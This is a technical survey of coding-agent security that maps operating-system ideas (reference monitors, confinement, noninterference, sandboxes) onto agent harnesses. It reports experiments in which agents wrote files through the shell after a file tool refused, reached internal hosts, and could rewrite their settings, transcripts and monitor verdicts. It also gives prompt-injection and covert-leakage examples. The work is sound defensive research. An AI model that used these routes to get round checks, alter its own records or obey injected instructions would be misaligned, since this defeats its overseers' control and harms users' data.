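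In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues took 116 mechanisms in 19 groups from operating-system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in current agents. This way, the list isn't limited to what agent developers have already thought of.

| Verdict | Number | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over | 11 | The agent has the mechanism with essentially the same behavior |
| Degraded | 26 | The function exists, but its protection depends on the model's cooperation or on a check that another path avoids |
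| Missing | 65 | They found no counterpart |
| Mutated | 14 | The mechanism exists but behaves differently, as when resuming a session restores its text and not its state |

They also marked nine mechanisms as raising a problem with no precedent in operating systems, such as a resource (tokens) that is also money. Most of the missing mechanisms are protections. Only four of the 11 that carried over are protections: hooks that intercept tool calls, separate address spaces, virtualization and sandboxing. All four act at the boundary between the agent and its host.

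Li and colleagues deliberately graded the inside of the agent, so a sandbox around it changes none of their verdicts. The 65 missing mechanisms therefore don't amount to 65 gaps in a typical installation. For example, all six mechanisms for resource accounting are listed as missing, yet an administrator can still limit an agent's memory and processor time with control groups. The evidence is also uneven, since 84 of the 116 verdicts rest on the researchers' own analysis of documentation and design. Of the 25 they tested, two changed, both from missing to degraded.

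### Thirteen experiments on three agents

The tests covered Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model in containers with no route to the internet. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the tool calls, which shows what the harness blocks regardless of the model. In others, the model chose its own actions, usually in five runs per condition. Even an outcome seen in all five runs is compatible with a true rate as low as 57%, so these small samples are better evidence of whether something can happen than of how often it does.

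Many of the worst results come from "bypass" mode, in which the user has turned approvals off. These show which limits the harness's code still enforces without approvals. The results are relevant to each part of complete mediation.

**Every access.** Gemini CLI's file tool refused to write outside the project even in bypass mode, but a shell command could write to the same place under Gemini CLI, Claude Code, and Codex CLI. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI's agent wrote the file through the shell, four times after the file tool had refused. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI likewise checked the destination, but shell commands reached an internal host under all three harnesses. With a real model, Codex CLI's agent reached that host in all five runs and Gemini CLI's in one. Claude Code's agent never tried, which Li and colleagues attribute to the model's choice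 and not to the harness.

When a subagent finishes, the harness passes its report to the parent model with a label identifying the sender. Claude Code and Gemini CLI formatted reports so that a false label inside one could be distinguished from the real label. In Codex CLI, false and real labels looked the same. The experiment did not measure whether the parent model mistook false labels for real ones.

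When resuming a saved session, all three harnesses accepted a forged entry and presented it to the model as a message from the user, in all eight runs of each. None of them restored the old permission mode, which is safer than restoring it. Claude Code did keep a scheduled task, but the task never ran in the tests.

In all 45 runs, subagents had the same power to write outside the project as their parents, so delegation never reduced an agent's authority. Permissions that expire are also vulnerable because they depend on a reliable clock. A false date in a note had no effect in 30 runs because the agents looked up the date themselves, but when a tool gave a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs.

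In a few places, the model compensated for a missing check. Most of the harnesses' file tools would overwrite a change that somebody else had just made, but the real model preserved such changes in all 99 runs, usually by rereading the file first. This makes accidental overwrites less likely, but it doesn't provide mediation, because the protection disappears whenever the model behaves differently.

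### Checks and records that the agent can rewrite

A guest cannot easily tamper with its hypervisor because no address the guest can use maps to the hypervisor's memory. A harness rarely has this protection. It normally runs under the account of the person who started it, and so do the shell commands it launches. Operating systems mainly protect users from one another, so without a sandbox, a command can change any file the harness can.

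Li and colleagues found that in bypass mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files. Gemini CLI's agent could also do so in the mode that accepts edits automatically. They did not test whether the harness then adopted the new settings. They also found that under every harness, a process could read secrets held by another process of the same user.

Using a second model as the monitor doesn't remove the problem. The monitors in Claude Code and Codex CLI both read text that the agent writes, and Codex CLI stores its reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent can modify. When Li and colleagues replaced the monitors' replies with errors or silence, both monitors blocked the action every time, although only after one to three minutes of retries. The experiment didn't test how easily an agent could persuade the monitors to approve a harmful action.

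Logs have the same weakness, since the agents in Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI's agent tried and failed, but only because a filter meant for something else stopped it. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss whether a reliable record of break-ins could replace stronger protection. They compare this approach to putting an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet, so that a thief can take the papers only by visibly damaging the cabinet. They note that computer systems seldom use it because a clever attacker can undo the damage, including the record. An agent's transcript is therefore useful for reconstructing an honest mistake but is poor evidence when the agent has a reason to alter it.

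The obvious fix is to put the check and the log where the agent can't write. A separate user account on the same machine helps, provided the kernel isn't compromised. KAIROS goes further by keeping its monitor outside the agent's virtual machine. *guardscope* applies the same principle to measurement, since the controls under test cannot select or modify the kernel sensor that checks their logs. Li and colleagues want an append-only record of every tool call, kept outside the agent, that links each action to the document or tool result that prompted it.

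### AgentKernel and the meaning of an action

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents need a mandatory layer in the style of an operating system rather than optional add-ons. It notes that even good governance products usually run in the same process as the agent. Microsoft describes its own toolkit as "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation". Putting the check in the model's context is worse, because one successful injection can subvert both the check and the action.

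The usual reply is that a lower layer cannot determine what an action means. Zou and colleagues largely accept this. A planted instruction in a tool's result is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. If an agent writes a file based on a false entry in its memory, the kernel handles an ordinary write. Delegating too much authority to a subagent appears at that layer as one process sending a message to another. Zou and colleagues compare the problem to that of network filters, which cannot recognize a database attack inside the packets they inspect.

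Their design therefore has two levels. The upper one controls the agent's only routes to its model, its tools and its stored memory. It labels incoming text by origin, tracks those labels through memory and checks each tool call. The permissions that apply are those that every party has granted:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx,

where the three sets come from the developer, the operator and the current context. If the developer permits reading, writing and network access, the operator permits reading and writing, and the context permits only reading, the agent can only read. A careless operator cannot grant more than the developer allowed.

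The lower level turns each approved tool call into a list of files and network addresses that the call may use. It installs the list in the Linux kernel before the tool starts, and every process the tool launches inherits it. If a process goes outside the list, the system pauses that process.

This is a sensible answer to the loss of meaning, because access is decided where the context is available and enforced where programs cannot avoid it. The list is difficult to write because someone has to predict what a command will need before it runs. A test suite, for example, might legitimately use temporary files, a local database and a package server. The tests fail if the list is too short, but a generous list gives the same broad access to a test that the agent wrote a minute ago.

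Complete mediation is also less certain than the word "non-bypassable" suggests. Zou and colleagues assume that the host's kernel is correct and that the agent has no other route to its model, tools or storage. They say that mediation is incomplete if the agent keeps, for example, a spare credential. *guardscope* gives reasons to test such assumptions. ActPlane uses the same kernel facility and still missed a network message. A job that the agent hands to a scheduler runs outside the tool's family of processes, so it would not inherit the list, and the system would have to stop it at submission. The case for AgentKernel rests on its architecture, and there are no measurements yet of how many paths an implementation covers.

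Neither level can replace the other. A check with more context should be able to narrow what the kernel allows but never widen it. AgentKernel follows this rule, but Claude Code's optional retry breaks it because it can rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox.

### Small enough to verify

Li and colleagues also graded eleven kinds of defense on Anderson's three conditions, which require a defense to be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass and verifiable. Rules in the system prompt and markers that set untrusted text apart fail all three. Training a model to rank some instructions above others, or to separate instructions from data, partly meets the second condition and fails the other two. All seven defenses outside the model meet the first two conditions, and three of them also fully meet the third: a language for runtime rules, a formal policy engine and host sandboxes.

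Li and colleagues' main conclusion, that a rule in the prompt cannot be a reference monitor, is hard to dispute, but their passing grades are generous. They rate tool-call hooks as impossible to bypass, but only for the calls that reach the hooks, and they also showed the same write succeeding by another route. They explain that they are grading a mechanism and not a whole system. However, Anderson's original condition covers all references by any program, so a hook on one path meets it only partly at best. The tamper-proof rating likewise holds only where the agent cannot change the settings that turn the hooks on.

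The grade for host sandboxes depends on what "verifiable" means. The audit calls a defense verifiable if someone can check its policy in advance. This usefully distinguishes a sandbox, whose rules a person can read, from a monitor whose decisions come from a language model. But even if a policy such as "no writes outside this directory" is clear, the code that enforces it can have a bug.

The 1972 condition requires the mechanism's code to be small enough to show that it is complete and correctly implemented. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2*, equates this with making the mechanism capable of proof. GCOS III was already too large, and a Linux sandbox relies on a far larger kernel. Any one machine loads only part of Linux's code, but that part is still far larger than what Anderson had in mind. Li and colleagues cite the much smaller seL4 microkernel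 to show that a real kernel can meet this condition.

Testing can't establish that a mechanism is secure. The Air Force panel had watched teams of experts break into one system after another, and Anderson argued that if such a team ever failed, the system's security would still be unknown. By the original standard, then, the policy of an ordinary host sandbox can be verified, but its mechanism has not been.

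## Confinement and information flow

A monitor could meet all three of Anderson's conditions and still allow a program to leak a secret. It controls whether the program may read a file or contact a server, but not what the program does with the file's contents in between. Virtualization theory has a similar gap because its equivalence condition exempts timing. Two guests that are isolated under Popek and Goldberg's 1974 criteria can still signal to each other by varying how much they use the processor.

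### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. A wrong answer at least gives the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. A program is confined if it cannot pass information to anyone except its caller. Lampson sorted the ways out into three groups:

- Storage channels are anything the system stores that the program can change and an outsider can read. Files are the obvious case, but a lock that stops two programs from opening the same file can also carry a signal.
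- Legitimate channels are outputs the program is supposed to produce, such as the bill for its services. The program's owner has to receive a copy, and the amount can encode data.
- Covert channels were never meant to carry information at all. The program's effect on the speed of the system is one. Such a channel is noisy, but a suitable code gets the message through reliably, however small the effect, as long as it is not zero.

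A program that called no other program would be confined, but this is impractical because even routine requests to the operating system can leak information. Lampson therefore required only that anything a confined program calls be trusted or confined. The caller must also determine everything the program puts into the legitimate and covert channels. For example, the caller could work out the bill from a published price list. The supervisor would have to enforce the caller's choices, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding unnecessary disk accesses. If that is too inefficient, the caller can accept some leakage and limit its rate.

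Timing is the hardest part of confinement. According to Purdue University's lecture notes, Steven Lipner argued in 1975 that each program would have to see a virtual time that depended only on its own activity. This would slow the system unreasonably, and it might not work, since users also have a sense of time outside the computer.

Many agents are designed to store memories between sessions, which breaks Lampson's rule that a confined program must keep nothing from one call to the next.

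### Noninterference

Lampson listed channels but could not show that the list was complete. In 1982, Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer avoided the need for a list with a definition based on whether one group's actions affect what another group observes.

Purdue University's *Noninterference* sets out their model. A system starts in state s₀. The function do gives the next state after a user issues a command, and out(s, u) is what user u sees in state s. Let do\* run a whole sequence of commands w, and let P_G(w) be the same sequence with every command from group G deleted. Then G does not interfere with another group G′ if, for every sequence w and every user u in G′,

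out(do\*(s₀, w), u) = out(do\*(s₀, P_G(w)), u).

Suppose Alice and Bob share a disk with ten blocks, but neither can open the other's files. The state is (a, b), the number of blocks each has used, and each "save" command uses one more. Bob's screen shows the free space, 10 − a − b. If Alice saves three times and Bob twice, the screen shows 5. If Alice's commands are deleted, it shows 8. Alice therefore interferes with Bob, and could send him a number by choosing how much space to fill.

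If each user instead gets five blocks and Bob's screen shows 5 − b, the screen shows 3 with or without Alice's commands. Checking single commands is enough to prove that Alice's commands don't affect Bob's screen in any sequence. Alice's commands never change b, and both the effect of Bob's commands on b and what his screen shows depend only on b. Goguen and Meseguer later generalized this method of proof under the name "unwinding". Barthe (2026) explains in *Formalization of security* that unwinding reduces noninterference to simpler lemmas about one step of execution.

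The definition covers only what the model counts as output. Suppose the disk slows down whenever Alice saves a file. She can still signal to Bob if he has a clock, but a proof whose output function *out* omits time will not show it.

Barthe also describes how the same definition covers both confidentiality, where secrets must not affect what the public sees, and integrity, where untrusted inputs must not affect trusted parts of the system. Prompt injection is first a failure of integrity, and it also becomes a failure of confidentiality if the injected instruction is to send out the user's data.

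### The separation kernel

Rushby (1981), in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems*, criticized both types of security kernel then in use. One type checked each access against recorded permissions, which protected files but could not control leaks through covert paths. The other enforced a single information flow policy on the whole system, but ordinary work repeatedly required exceptions. The Guard, for instance, passed messages between a secret network and a less secret one. An officer had to approve messages to the less secret network, but the kernel allowed information to flow only towards the secret one. The designers therefore had to send the approved messages through trusted processes that bypassed this rule, and verifying those processes took far more work than planned.

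Rushby instead imagined each component in its own box, with its own computer and a few cables to other boxes. A separation kernel reproduces this arrangement on one processor. Each partition should behave as if it were on its own machine, and information should move between partitions only along the intended cables. The kernel enforces only this separation and leaves all other policies to components placed on the cables. Engineers can verify each of these components separately.

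Rushby's criterion resembles equivalence in the 1974 theorem, but it also restricts what partitions can learn from one another. In one of his examples, a device encrypts a computer's traffic before it reaches a network. Packet headers have to bypass the encryption, so a small program called a censor checks that the unencrypted data looks like a header. The censor cannot stop every leak, but it can reduce the rate of leakage to an acceptable level.

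Ordinary noninterference cannot express the requirement that the computer affect the network only through the censor. If the computer may affect the censor and the censor may affect the network, the definition also lets the computer affect the network directly. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) develops a version for policies that allow influence only through a chosen intermediary. The seL4 microkernel has a machine-checked proof of confidentiality in this tradition. Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor for AI models, would add physical separation by giving the model its own processor cores.

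### A confidential file and an approved server

Suppose an agent is allowed to read a salary file and to send reports to one approved server. Outside contractors can read that server's log. The personnel office has just entered a salary of 52,000 in the file.

| Step | Question for the monitor | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads the salary file | May this agent read this file? | Yes |
| The agent writes a status report in its context | None, because it accesses nothing | – |
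| The agent sends the report to the server | Is this server approved? | Yes |
| A contractor reads the log | May this contractor read this log? | Yes |

If the report mentions the salary, the monitor has still checked every access and applied its policy correctly, but noninterference fails. With G as the personnel office and G′ as the contractors, the contractors see 52,000 when the office's command is in the sequence but not when it is deleted. A virtual machine around the agent would not change this, because both the file and the server are among the resources allotted to it.

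Scanning each report for salaries would have the same weakness as text matching in KAIROS, since a determined agent can disguise the figure, for example by encoding it in its choice of harmless-looking reports. Lampson's fallback was to limit the rate of leakage. If the agent must send exactly ten reports a day, at fixed times, each chosen from 16 standard forms, it can reveal at most 10 × log₂ 16 = 40 bits a day. That is enough to leak a twelve-digit account number in one day, but a one-megabyte file would take about 200,000 days.

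Noninterference would hold if one agent read the file, another sent the reports, and nothing passed between them. This design works only if the reports need nothing from the file.

### Labels that follow the data

Information-flow control tries to catch leaks by labeling data and carrying the labels along as programs use the data. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a shell for agents, explains one common scheme in which each label lists the people who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text derived from both.

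In the salary example, the file's label contains only the personnel office. Once the agent has read the file, its own label shrinks to the same set. The log is open to contractors, who are not in the set, so the monitor blocks the report. It would block even a report that the build had finished, because it cannot determine which parts of the context influenced the text.

Forbidding all information flow is a serious problem for language models. *GIF* (2026) points out that any token may weakly affect any later one, so an analysis that allows no flow at all either is too conservative or requires too much computation. *PACE* (2026), on enforcing limits on tool use, runs into the same problem. It proves that the output of a piece of trusted code is independent of a secret, but only by assuming that the model chose the code's inputs independently of the secret, which amounts to assuming noninterference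 of the model itself.

### The objection from usefulness

Even a perfect analysis would not make strict noninterference suitable for most agents. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that answers meeting requests with the user's availability. The assistant is meant to disclose private data to people who write in, so it violates confidentiality whenever it works properly. An agent that pays invoices likewise violates integrity, because an untrusted document determines the amount.

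This objection is convincing against requiring noninterference for the whole agent. It is weaker against applying noninterference to only some paths through the agent, as most recent designs do. These designs release particular pieces of information under a rule, ask someone to confirm them, or replace noninterference with a weaker requirement.

### Controlled release

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, start from what happens after a refusal. Their label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of permitted readers and t is a level of trust. When an agent with label (R, t) takes in a result labelled (R′, t′), its new label is

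(R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

The label can therefore only get more restrictive. They prove that if the monitor blocks a call because the label is too restrictive, no amount of further reading will unblock it. An ordinary system would leave the agent stuck, whereas APPA offers it several ways forward:

- An authority, which may be a person, a rule or another model, approves that exact call. The approval covers nothing else and leaves the label unchanged.
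- A registered program produces a cleaned copy of the data, for example with names removed, and the copy gets a less restrictive label.
- If the trouble is a tool result with no label, a registered program assigns one, up to a preset limit.

The agent can also avoid the problem by doing the reading in a child branch, a temporary copy of itself that starts with the same label. In one example, a support agent needs details from a public web page, so the child reads the page and returns only a ticket number, a severity and a component name, in a format fixed beforehand. The system then discards the child's context. A malicious page can still make the child return the wrong severity, and even a short list of options can carry a little information. APPA leaves the deployer to decide whether to trust the returned values.

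APPA checks a call against the label that the agent would have afterwards. This matters for tools that read and send in one operation. For example, one test tool reads a confidential ledger and emails it. A monitor that checked only the agent's label from before the call would approve the email, because that label would not yet reflect the ledger's confidentiality.

In tests with three models, Kravchenko and colleagues saw no successful attacks in 1,320 protected episodes. On their own set of 20 corporate scenarios, agents completed 88% to 90% of tasks. For one model, completion fell from 88% to 35% when they removed the suggested ways forward, and to 56.5% when they removed child branches. Security did not change in either case, so recovery accounts for most of the usefulness. The episodes repeat a small number of task designs, so the absence of successful attacks is weaker evidence than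 it would be from 1,320 independent trials.

APPA assumes nothing about the model's behavior, but it assumes that every tool's declared label is accurate and that the monitor and the registered programs work correctly. It does not cover covert timing channels, and Kravchenko and colleagues say that their guarantee is "not general noninterference". In the salary example, APPA would hold back the report until an authority approved it, but the authority might not notice a figure hidden in the choice of words.

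Other designs narrow what each release permits. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) allows a file path from a build log to fill the path field of a tool call, but not to choose the tool or mark a change as approved. In 400 tests on code repositories, no unauthorized value or action was allowed, and the agents safely completed 231 of the tasks. Zhang's Agent libOS limits each release to one recipient, one exact payload and one use. Neither paper claims noninterference for the model, and Agent libOS cannot control what the recipient does next.

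### Confirmation and persistent memory

Stored memory makes prompt injection harder to contain, because text that an agent saves from a web page today may affect what it does next month. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) keeps such text away from a protected model, which plans and acts. A second model, which has no tools, searches the untrusted memory, and the protected model receives only a handle, a reference that reveals nothing about the contents. Before the protected model can read the text or use it in a sensitive tool, a gate displays the exact value, and the user or a verifying model must confirm it.

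Jiang and colleagues prove two theorems about this arrangement and check the single-user core in Lean 4, a proof assistant. Under the Action Integrity theorem, every argument that reaches a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or a value confirmed, byte for byte, for that tool.

Reasoning Integrity compares two runs, ρ₁ and ρ₂, that have the same starting view, user inputs, random choices and schedule. Their untrusted content may differ in any way. The theorem states that

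DT(ρ₁) = DT(ρ₂) ⟹ Beh(ρ₁) = Beh(ρ₂),

where DT is the record of everything the gate displayed and every decision made there, and Beh is the sequence of the protected model's operations, tool calls and replies. Strict noninterference would require equal behavior in all such pairs of runs. Here, untrusted memory may affect the agent, but only through something the gate has shown.

The proofs hold for any strategy the model follows through the interface. They assume that labels depend on where data came from, that stored text never changes, and that the gate displays exactly what it releases. Action Integrity also assumes that a confirmation represents the user's actual authorization.

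When a user confirms a value for a tool, the confirmation is permanent and applies to every task, which the user might not expect. Someone who confirms an address for one email has also authorized it for later ones. Because Action Integrity concerns where a value came from, a salary that the user typed satisfies it no matter who receives the salary.

The tests used attacks that plant text in one session to take effect in another. With Kimi K2.5 and a memory that retrieves stored text by search, 80% of attacks succeeded without a defence. None succeeded with PerMIT when the model checked its own confirmations. The ordinary usefulness score with this setup was 89%, against 90% when every confirmation was correct. Even a gate that accepted everything let through at most 10% of attacks on any of the four models tested. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tried attacks that adapt to the verifying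 model, which are the most likely to get a bad value confirmed.

### Weaker properties

One way to weaken noninterference is to measure the information flow and act only when it is large. *GIF* estimates a passage's influence on a model's output from how much small changes to the passage shift the output's probabilities. A threshold on this measure could spare agents many unnecessary refusals. But Lampson's remark about noisy channels applies, because a determined agent with enough time can send a message through any nonzero effect.

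Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, instead compares the agent with a reference agent. Both follow a plan that a trusted planner fixed before either read anything untrusted, and both run under the same monitor. The reference agent reads untrusted text as data but never obeys it. The comparison yields three properties:

- Relative security: if an attacker can use the agent to tell two secrets apart, some input would let the attacker tell them apart using the reference.
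- Relative integrity: let TE(τ) be the ordered list of trusted inputs and effects in a run τ. If untrusted content can change this list, some reference run τ̂ must have TE(τ̂) = TE(τ).
- Relative robustness: relative integrity holds, and the reference runs that reproduce a leak also reproduce the trusted inputs and effects that went with it.

Suppose the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, and text in the invoice tells the agent to change the payee to Mallory. If the agent complies, relative integrity still holds, because an invoice that named Mallory as payee would have had the same effect on the reference. An agent that obeys "also pay Mallory £1000" violates the property, since no invoice makes the reference pay twice. The property therefore covers only what the injection adds, and whoever wrote the plan must deal with any weakness in the task itself.

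Relative robustness is needed because an attack can pass the other two tests separately. In one example, a support desk's model checks whether a customer's email contains the right credential, and an injected email causes it to accept anyone. Relative security holds because the reference also reveals whether a guessed credential is right. Relative integrity holds because an honest customer would have received the same reply. But the injected email works for every customer, while no single email to the reference works for two customers. Using ordinary code to compare the credentials fixes the problem.

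### The fence theorem

A fence removes tools from the agent. Dongol proves that an agent has all three properties, whatever its plan, if the monitor responds to the first untrusted read by revoking every tool that an injection could call, and no trusted input restores those tools. The proof matches the agent's run with a reference run step by step. When the agent attempts an injected call, the monitor denies it. The denied call has no outside effect, so the reference run doesn't need to take a matching step. The two runs end with the same list of effects.

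Several more familiar defences do less well:

| Defence | Relative security | Relative integrity | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence at the first untrusted read | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Fence after the untrusted read | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| List of allowed arguments | Holds | Fails | Fails |
| Separate model for untrusted text, without labels | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Marking untrusted text and telling the model not to obey it | Fails | Fails | Fails |
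| User approves a tool | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| User approves the exact call | Holds | Holds | Holds |

These verdicts are for small example agents, except the one for the fence at the first untrusted read. The last row also assumes that the model eventually stops obeying injections.

Removing a tool from an agent protects data only if it happens early enough. If an agent reads an email and then a salary before losing its sending tool, an injection in the email can make it send the salary. Removing the tool between the two reads protects the salary, but not anything already in memory. Removing tools also blocks legitimate calls, so an agent that loses its payment tool on opening a bill cannot pay the bill. In that case, limiting payments to a list of the user's known billers is more practical, but an injection can still make the agent pay one of them twice.

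Dongol shows that approval of the exact call can still fail against an attacker who sees when messages arrive. Suppose the user approves a reply and an injection tries to send a private value. The monitor blocks the attempt unless the value equals the approved reply. If they are equal, the message goes out one step early, and the attacker learns that they match. Dongol's later paper, which contains the results on integrity and robustness, does not model timing.

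The theorem does not need labels on individual pieces of data, but someone has to classify the sources correctly. A calendar that accepts invitations from strangers, for example, is not a trusted source. Every tool call and untrusted read must also pass through the monitor.

The fence theorem makes more restrictive assumptions about the model. The attacker may choose which text the model obeys and when, and an injected call may include any secret in memory. But the timing must follow a schedule fixed in advance, and each injection is a single call whose result the agent does not keep. The theorem does not cover a model that changes its approach in response to refusals, or one that leaks data without having read an instruction to do so. Dongol also excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no fixed plan to compare against. Coding agents usually work that way, so the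 theorem does not apply to them unless their harness is redesigned around a plan.

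## Containers, user-space kernels, virtual machines and microkernels compared

A coding agent usually chooses its own tool calls, and a call can start any program on the machine, so the layers beneath the harness have to restrict that program. These layers differ in which of the program's operations trap, which code handles the trap, and how much of that code the program shares with the rest of the computer.

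### Restrictions on a process

System calls already enter the kernel, so an operating system can restrict a program without any new kind of trap. The kernel only has to apply more rules to each call.

Linux restricts a guest mainly through two kernel facilities, seccomp and Landlock. Seccomp filters system calls by number and by the plain values of their arguments. It cannot follow an argument that points into the program's memory, so it can forbid opening files altogether but cannot distinguish one file name from another. Landlock covers much of what seccomp cannot, with rules about directories, TCP ports and some kinds of communication between processes. On macOS, Seatbelt also enforces a policy in the kernel. In all three cases, the guest shares the whole host kernel with every other program on the machine.

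*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines the two Linux facilities into a sandbox that needs no administrator rights. It makes each decision as early as it reliably can. It gives the kernel any limit known in advance, such as "write only in the project directory", before the program starts. If a decision depends on what the program does, such as which address it tries to reach, the kernel pauses the program and notifies a supervisor, an ordinary process outside the sandbox. The supervisor can refuse the system call, let it proceed or carry it out itself.

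Letting a checked call proceed is sometimes unsafe. When the guest asks to open a connection, for example, the address is in the guest's memory, where another part of the guest could change it after the check. Sandlock's supervisor therefore copies the address, checks the copy and makes the connection on the guest's behalf. This is trap-and-emulate applied to system calls. If neither the kernel's rules nor the supervisor can decide without such a race, Sandlock refuses the operation.

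The supervisor can also tighten the rules during a run. Installing packages requires network access, but the tests that follow may not, so the supervisor can remove that access when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn that matching a command's name is not a boundary, because hostile code can rename a tool or reimplement it.

Sandlock's resource control is weaker. It does not use control groups, so the supervisor counts processes and requested memory itself and limits processor time by repeatedly pausing the guest. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code but prefer control groups for containing a program that tries to exhaust the kernel's memory. Their threat model excludes kernel vulnerabilities and side channels.

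### Containers

A Linux container combines several mechanisms. Namespaces give it a separate file tree, process list and network. Control groups limit and reclaim the resources its processes use, and a default seccomp filter usually blocks some system calls. The host kernel handles every remaining system call.

The shared kernel is also the main weakness. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on Kubernetes (a system that manages containers across many machines), notes that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape. It recommends running the agent as an ordinary user, making the root file system read-only and dropping all of the kernel's special privileges. It also recommends a new sandbox for each session, because a persistent one can carry contamination from one user to the next. These settings reduce what an agent can do by accident or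 through a misconfiguration, but they leave the shared kernel in place.

### User-space kernels

In gVisor, the guest's system calls trap to a user-mode program called the Sentry. The Sentry has its own code for files, processes and networking, and makes a much smaller range of system calls to the host, so the guest usually cannot trigger a bug in a rarely used part of the host kernel. The host's control groups still apply, so an administrator can reclaim resources as with a container.

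For gVisor, equivalence means behaving like Linux rather than like a processor, and the Linux interface is very large. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, Perot and Chen (2026) ran OpenClaw and two other agents in gVisor, together with web browsers, a chat server and the models. Almost everything worked, but they had to change some settings to run Docker inside gVisor, and one service needed fixed network addresses instead of names. A program with administrator ("root") rights inside the sandbox has no such rights on the host. The kernel log inside the sandbox includes the line "Starting gVisor", so an agent that reads the log can tell that it is running in gVisor.

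Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation warns that the hosted service, which is based on gVisor, works well with many applications but not all. gVisor does not protect against every vulnerability in Nvidia's graphics processor (GPU) driver, and Google advises against letting sandboxed workloads take turns on one GPU because the GPU does not fully isolate them from each other. Resource control therefore holds for memory and processor time but not completely for the GPU.

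### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

In a virtual machine, the guest's system calls go to the guest's own kernel rather than the host's. The guest traps to the host when it executes an instruction that the hypervisor has reserved or uses a virtual device.

Firecracker, the microVM software behind AWS's Lambda service, relies on KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. KVM handles processor and memory traps and passes most device requests to Firecracker, which is an ordinary process on the host. According to the Firecracker project, Firecracker emulates only five devices. The guest shares KVM, the Firecracker program and the parts of the host kernel that Firecracker uses.

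*Tracekit Box* (2026) runs each agent job in its own Firecracker microVM, partly because the host can limit the guest to selected communication channels. Kata Containers applies the same principle to existing container software by running each container, or group of containers, in a lightweight virtual machine.

A full virtual machine traps in the same way but emulates more of a computer, and each additional emulated device adds code that the guest can reach. AWS reduces this problem with special hardware. *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* describes a deliberately minimal hypervisor and separate cards that handle input and output. Mark Ryland, AWS's director of security, described the hypervisor to Techstrong TV as "essentially software that only splits up the CPU and memory".

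Many hypervisors can reclaim memory from a virtual machine with a "balloon", a driver in the guest that requests memory from the guest's kernel and hands it to the host. Ballooning avoids slow disk writes but depends on the guest's cooperation, so a host that distrusts its guest must also be able to copy the guest's memory to disk or end the virtual machine.

### Microkernels

On a system built around the seL4 microkernel, an application opens a file by sending a message to a user-mode file server. The kernel checks that the application holds a capability, an unforgeable reference that lets it use the server. The file server then checks whether the application may open the file. The guest shares only this small kernel and any servers it uses. The program that allotted memory to the guest can revoke the guest's capability for that memory and take it back.

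The main obstacle to running a coding agent directly on seL4 is that the agent needs shells, compilers and package managers, most of which expect Linux or a similar system. The practical solution is to use seL4 as a hypervisor and run Linux in a virtual machine on top of it. The agent's programs then share the large Linux kernel with one another but not with the rest of the machine.

### One file, three places to decide

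Suppose a test runner tries to open a private key in the developer's home directory, outside the project.

**In a container**, the request goes to the host kernel, which looks for the path in the container's file tree. If the administrator left the home directory out, the kernel reports that no such file exists. Otherwise, it checks the file's permissions and any Landlock rules. The host kernel performs all of these checks itself and repeats them for each file.

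**In gVisor**, the request traps to the Sentry, which looks up the path in its own records and may reject the request. If the Sentry allows the request but does not already have the contents, it gets them from the host, where the kernel applies the limits on gVisor's own processes. A mistake in the Sentry's lookup can therefore expose only files that the host lets gVisor reach.

**In a Firecracker microVM**, the guest's kernel alone controls access to files. Firecracker receives only requests for numbered blocks on a virtual disk, without file names, so the host can protect the key only if it was kept off that disk. In that case, the test runner cannot read the key even after taking over the guest's kernel, unless it also gets past the hypervisor. If somebody copied the whole home directory onto the disk, including the key, the virtual machine does not protect the key from the agent.

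Some systems share a host directory with the virtual machine instead. Kata can use virtiofs, in which a program on the host serves files to the guest by name. The host can then control access to individual files again, but the file-serving program adds to the code that the guest can reach. Many developers want a shared directory so they can watch the agent's edits as they happen, but they have to choose its contents carefully.

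### The layers against the criteria

In the table, the guest is the model in the first row and a program started by the agent in every other row. The entries assume a sensible configuration.

| Layer | Equivalence | Resource control | Complete mediation | Tamper-proofness | Trusted computing base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness alone | Fails when a check refuses a call | Tokens and spending, but not running programs | Tool calls only | Weak | The harness, the host kernel and every program the harness starts |
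| Process restrictions | Good for permitted operations | Partial without control groups | Only operations that the rules cover | Good while the host kernel is sound | The whole host kernel, and any supervisor |
| Container | Good for Linux programs | Good with control groups | All system calls reach the host kernel | Good while the host kernel is sound | The whole host kernel and the container software |
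| gVisor | Good for most Linux programs | Good, except for shared GPUs | All system calls reach the Sentry | Better, since the guest reaches less of the host kernel | gVisor and the host kernel |
| MicroVM | Good, with few devices | Good | Everything that leaves the machine, nothing inside it | Strong | Firecracker and a host kernel that includes KVM |
| Full virtual machine | Closest to real hardware | Good | Everything that leaves the machine, nothing inside it | Strong, but weaker with more devices | The hypervisor and its devices, often with a host kernel |
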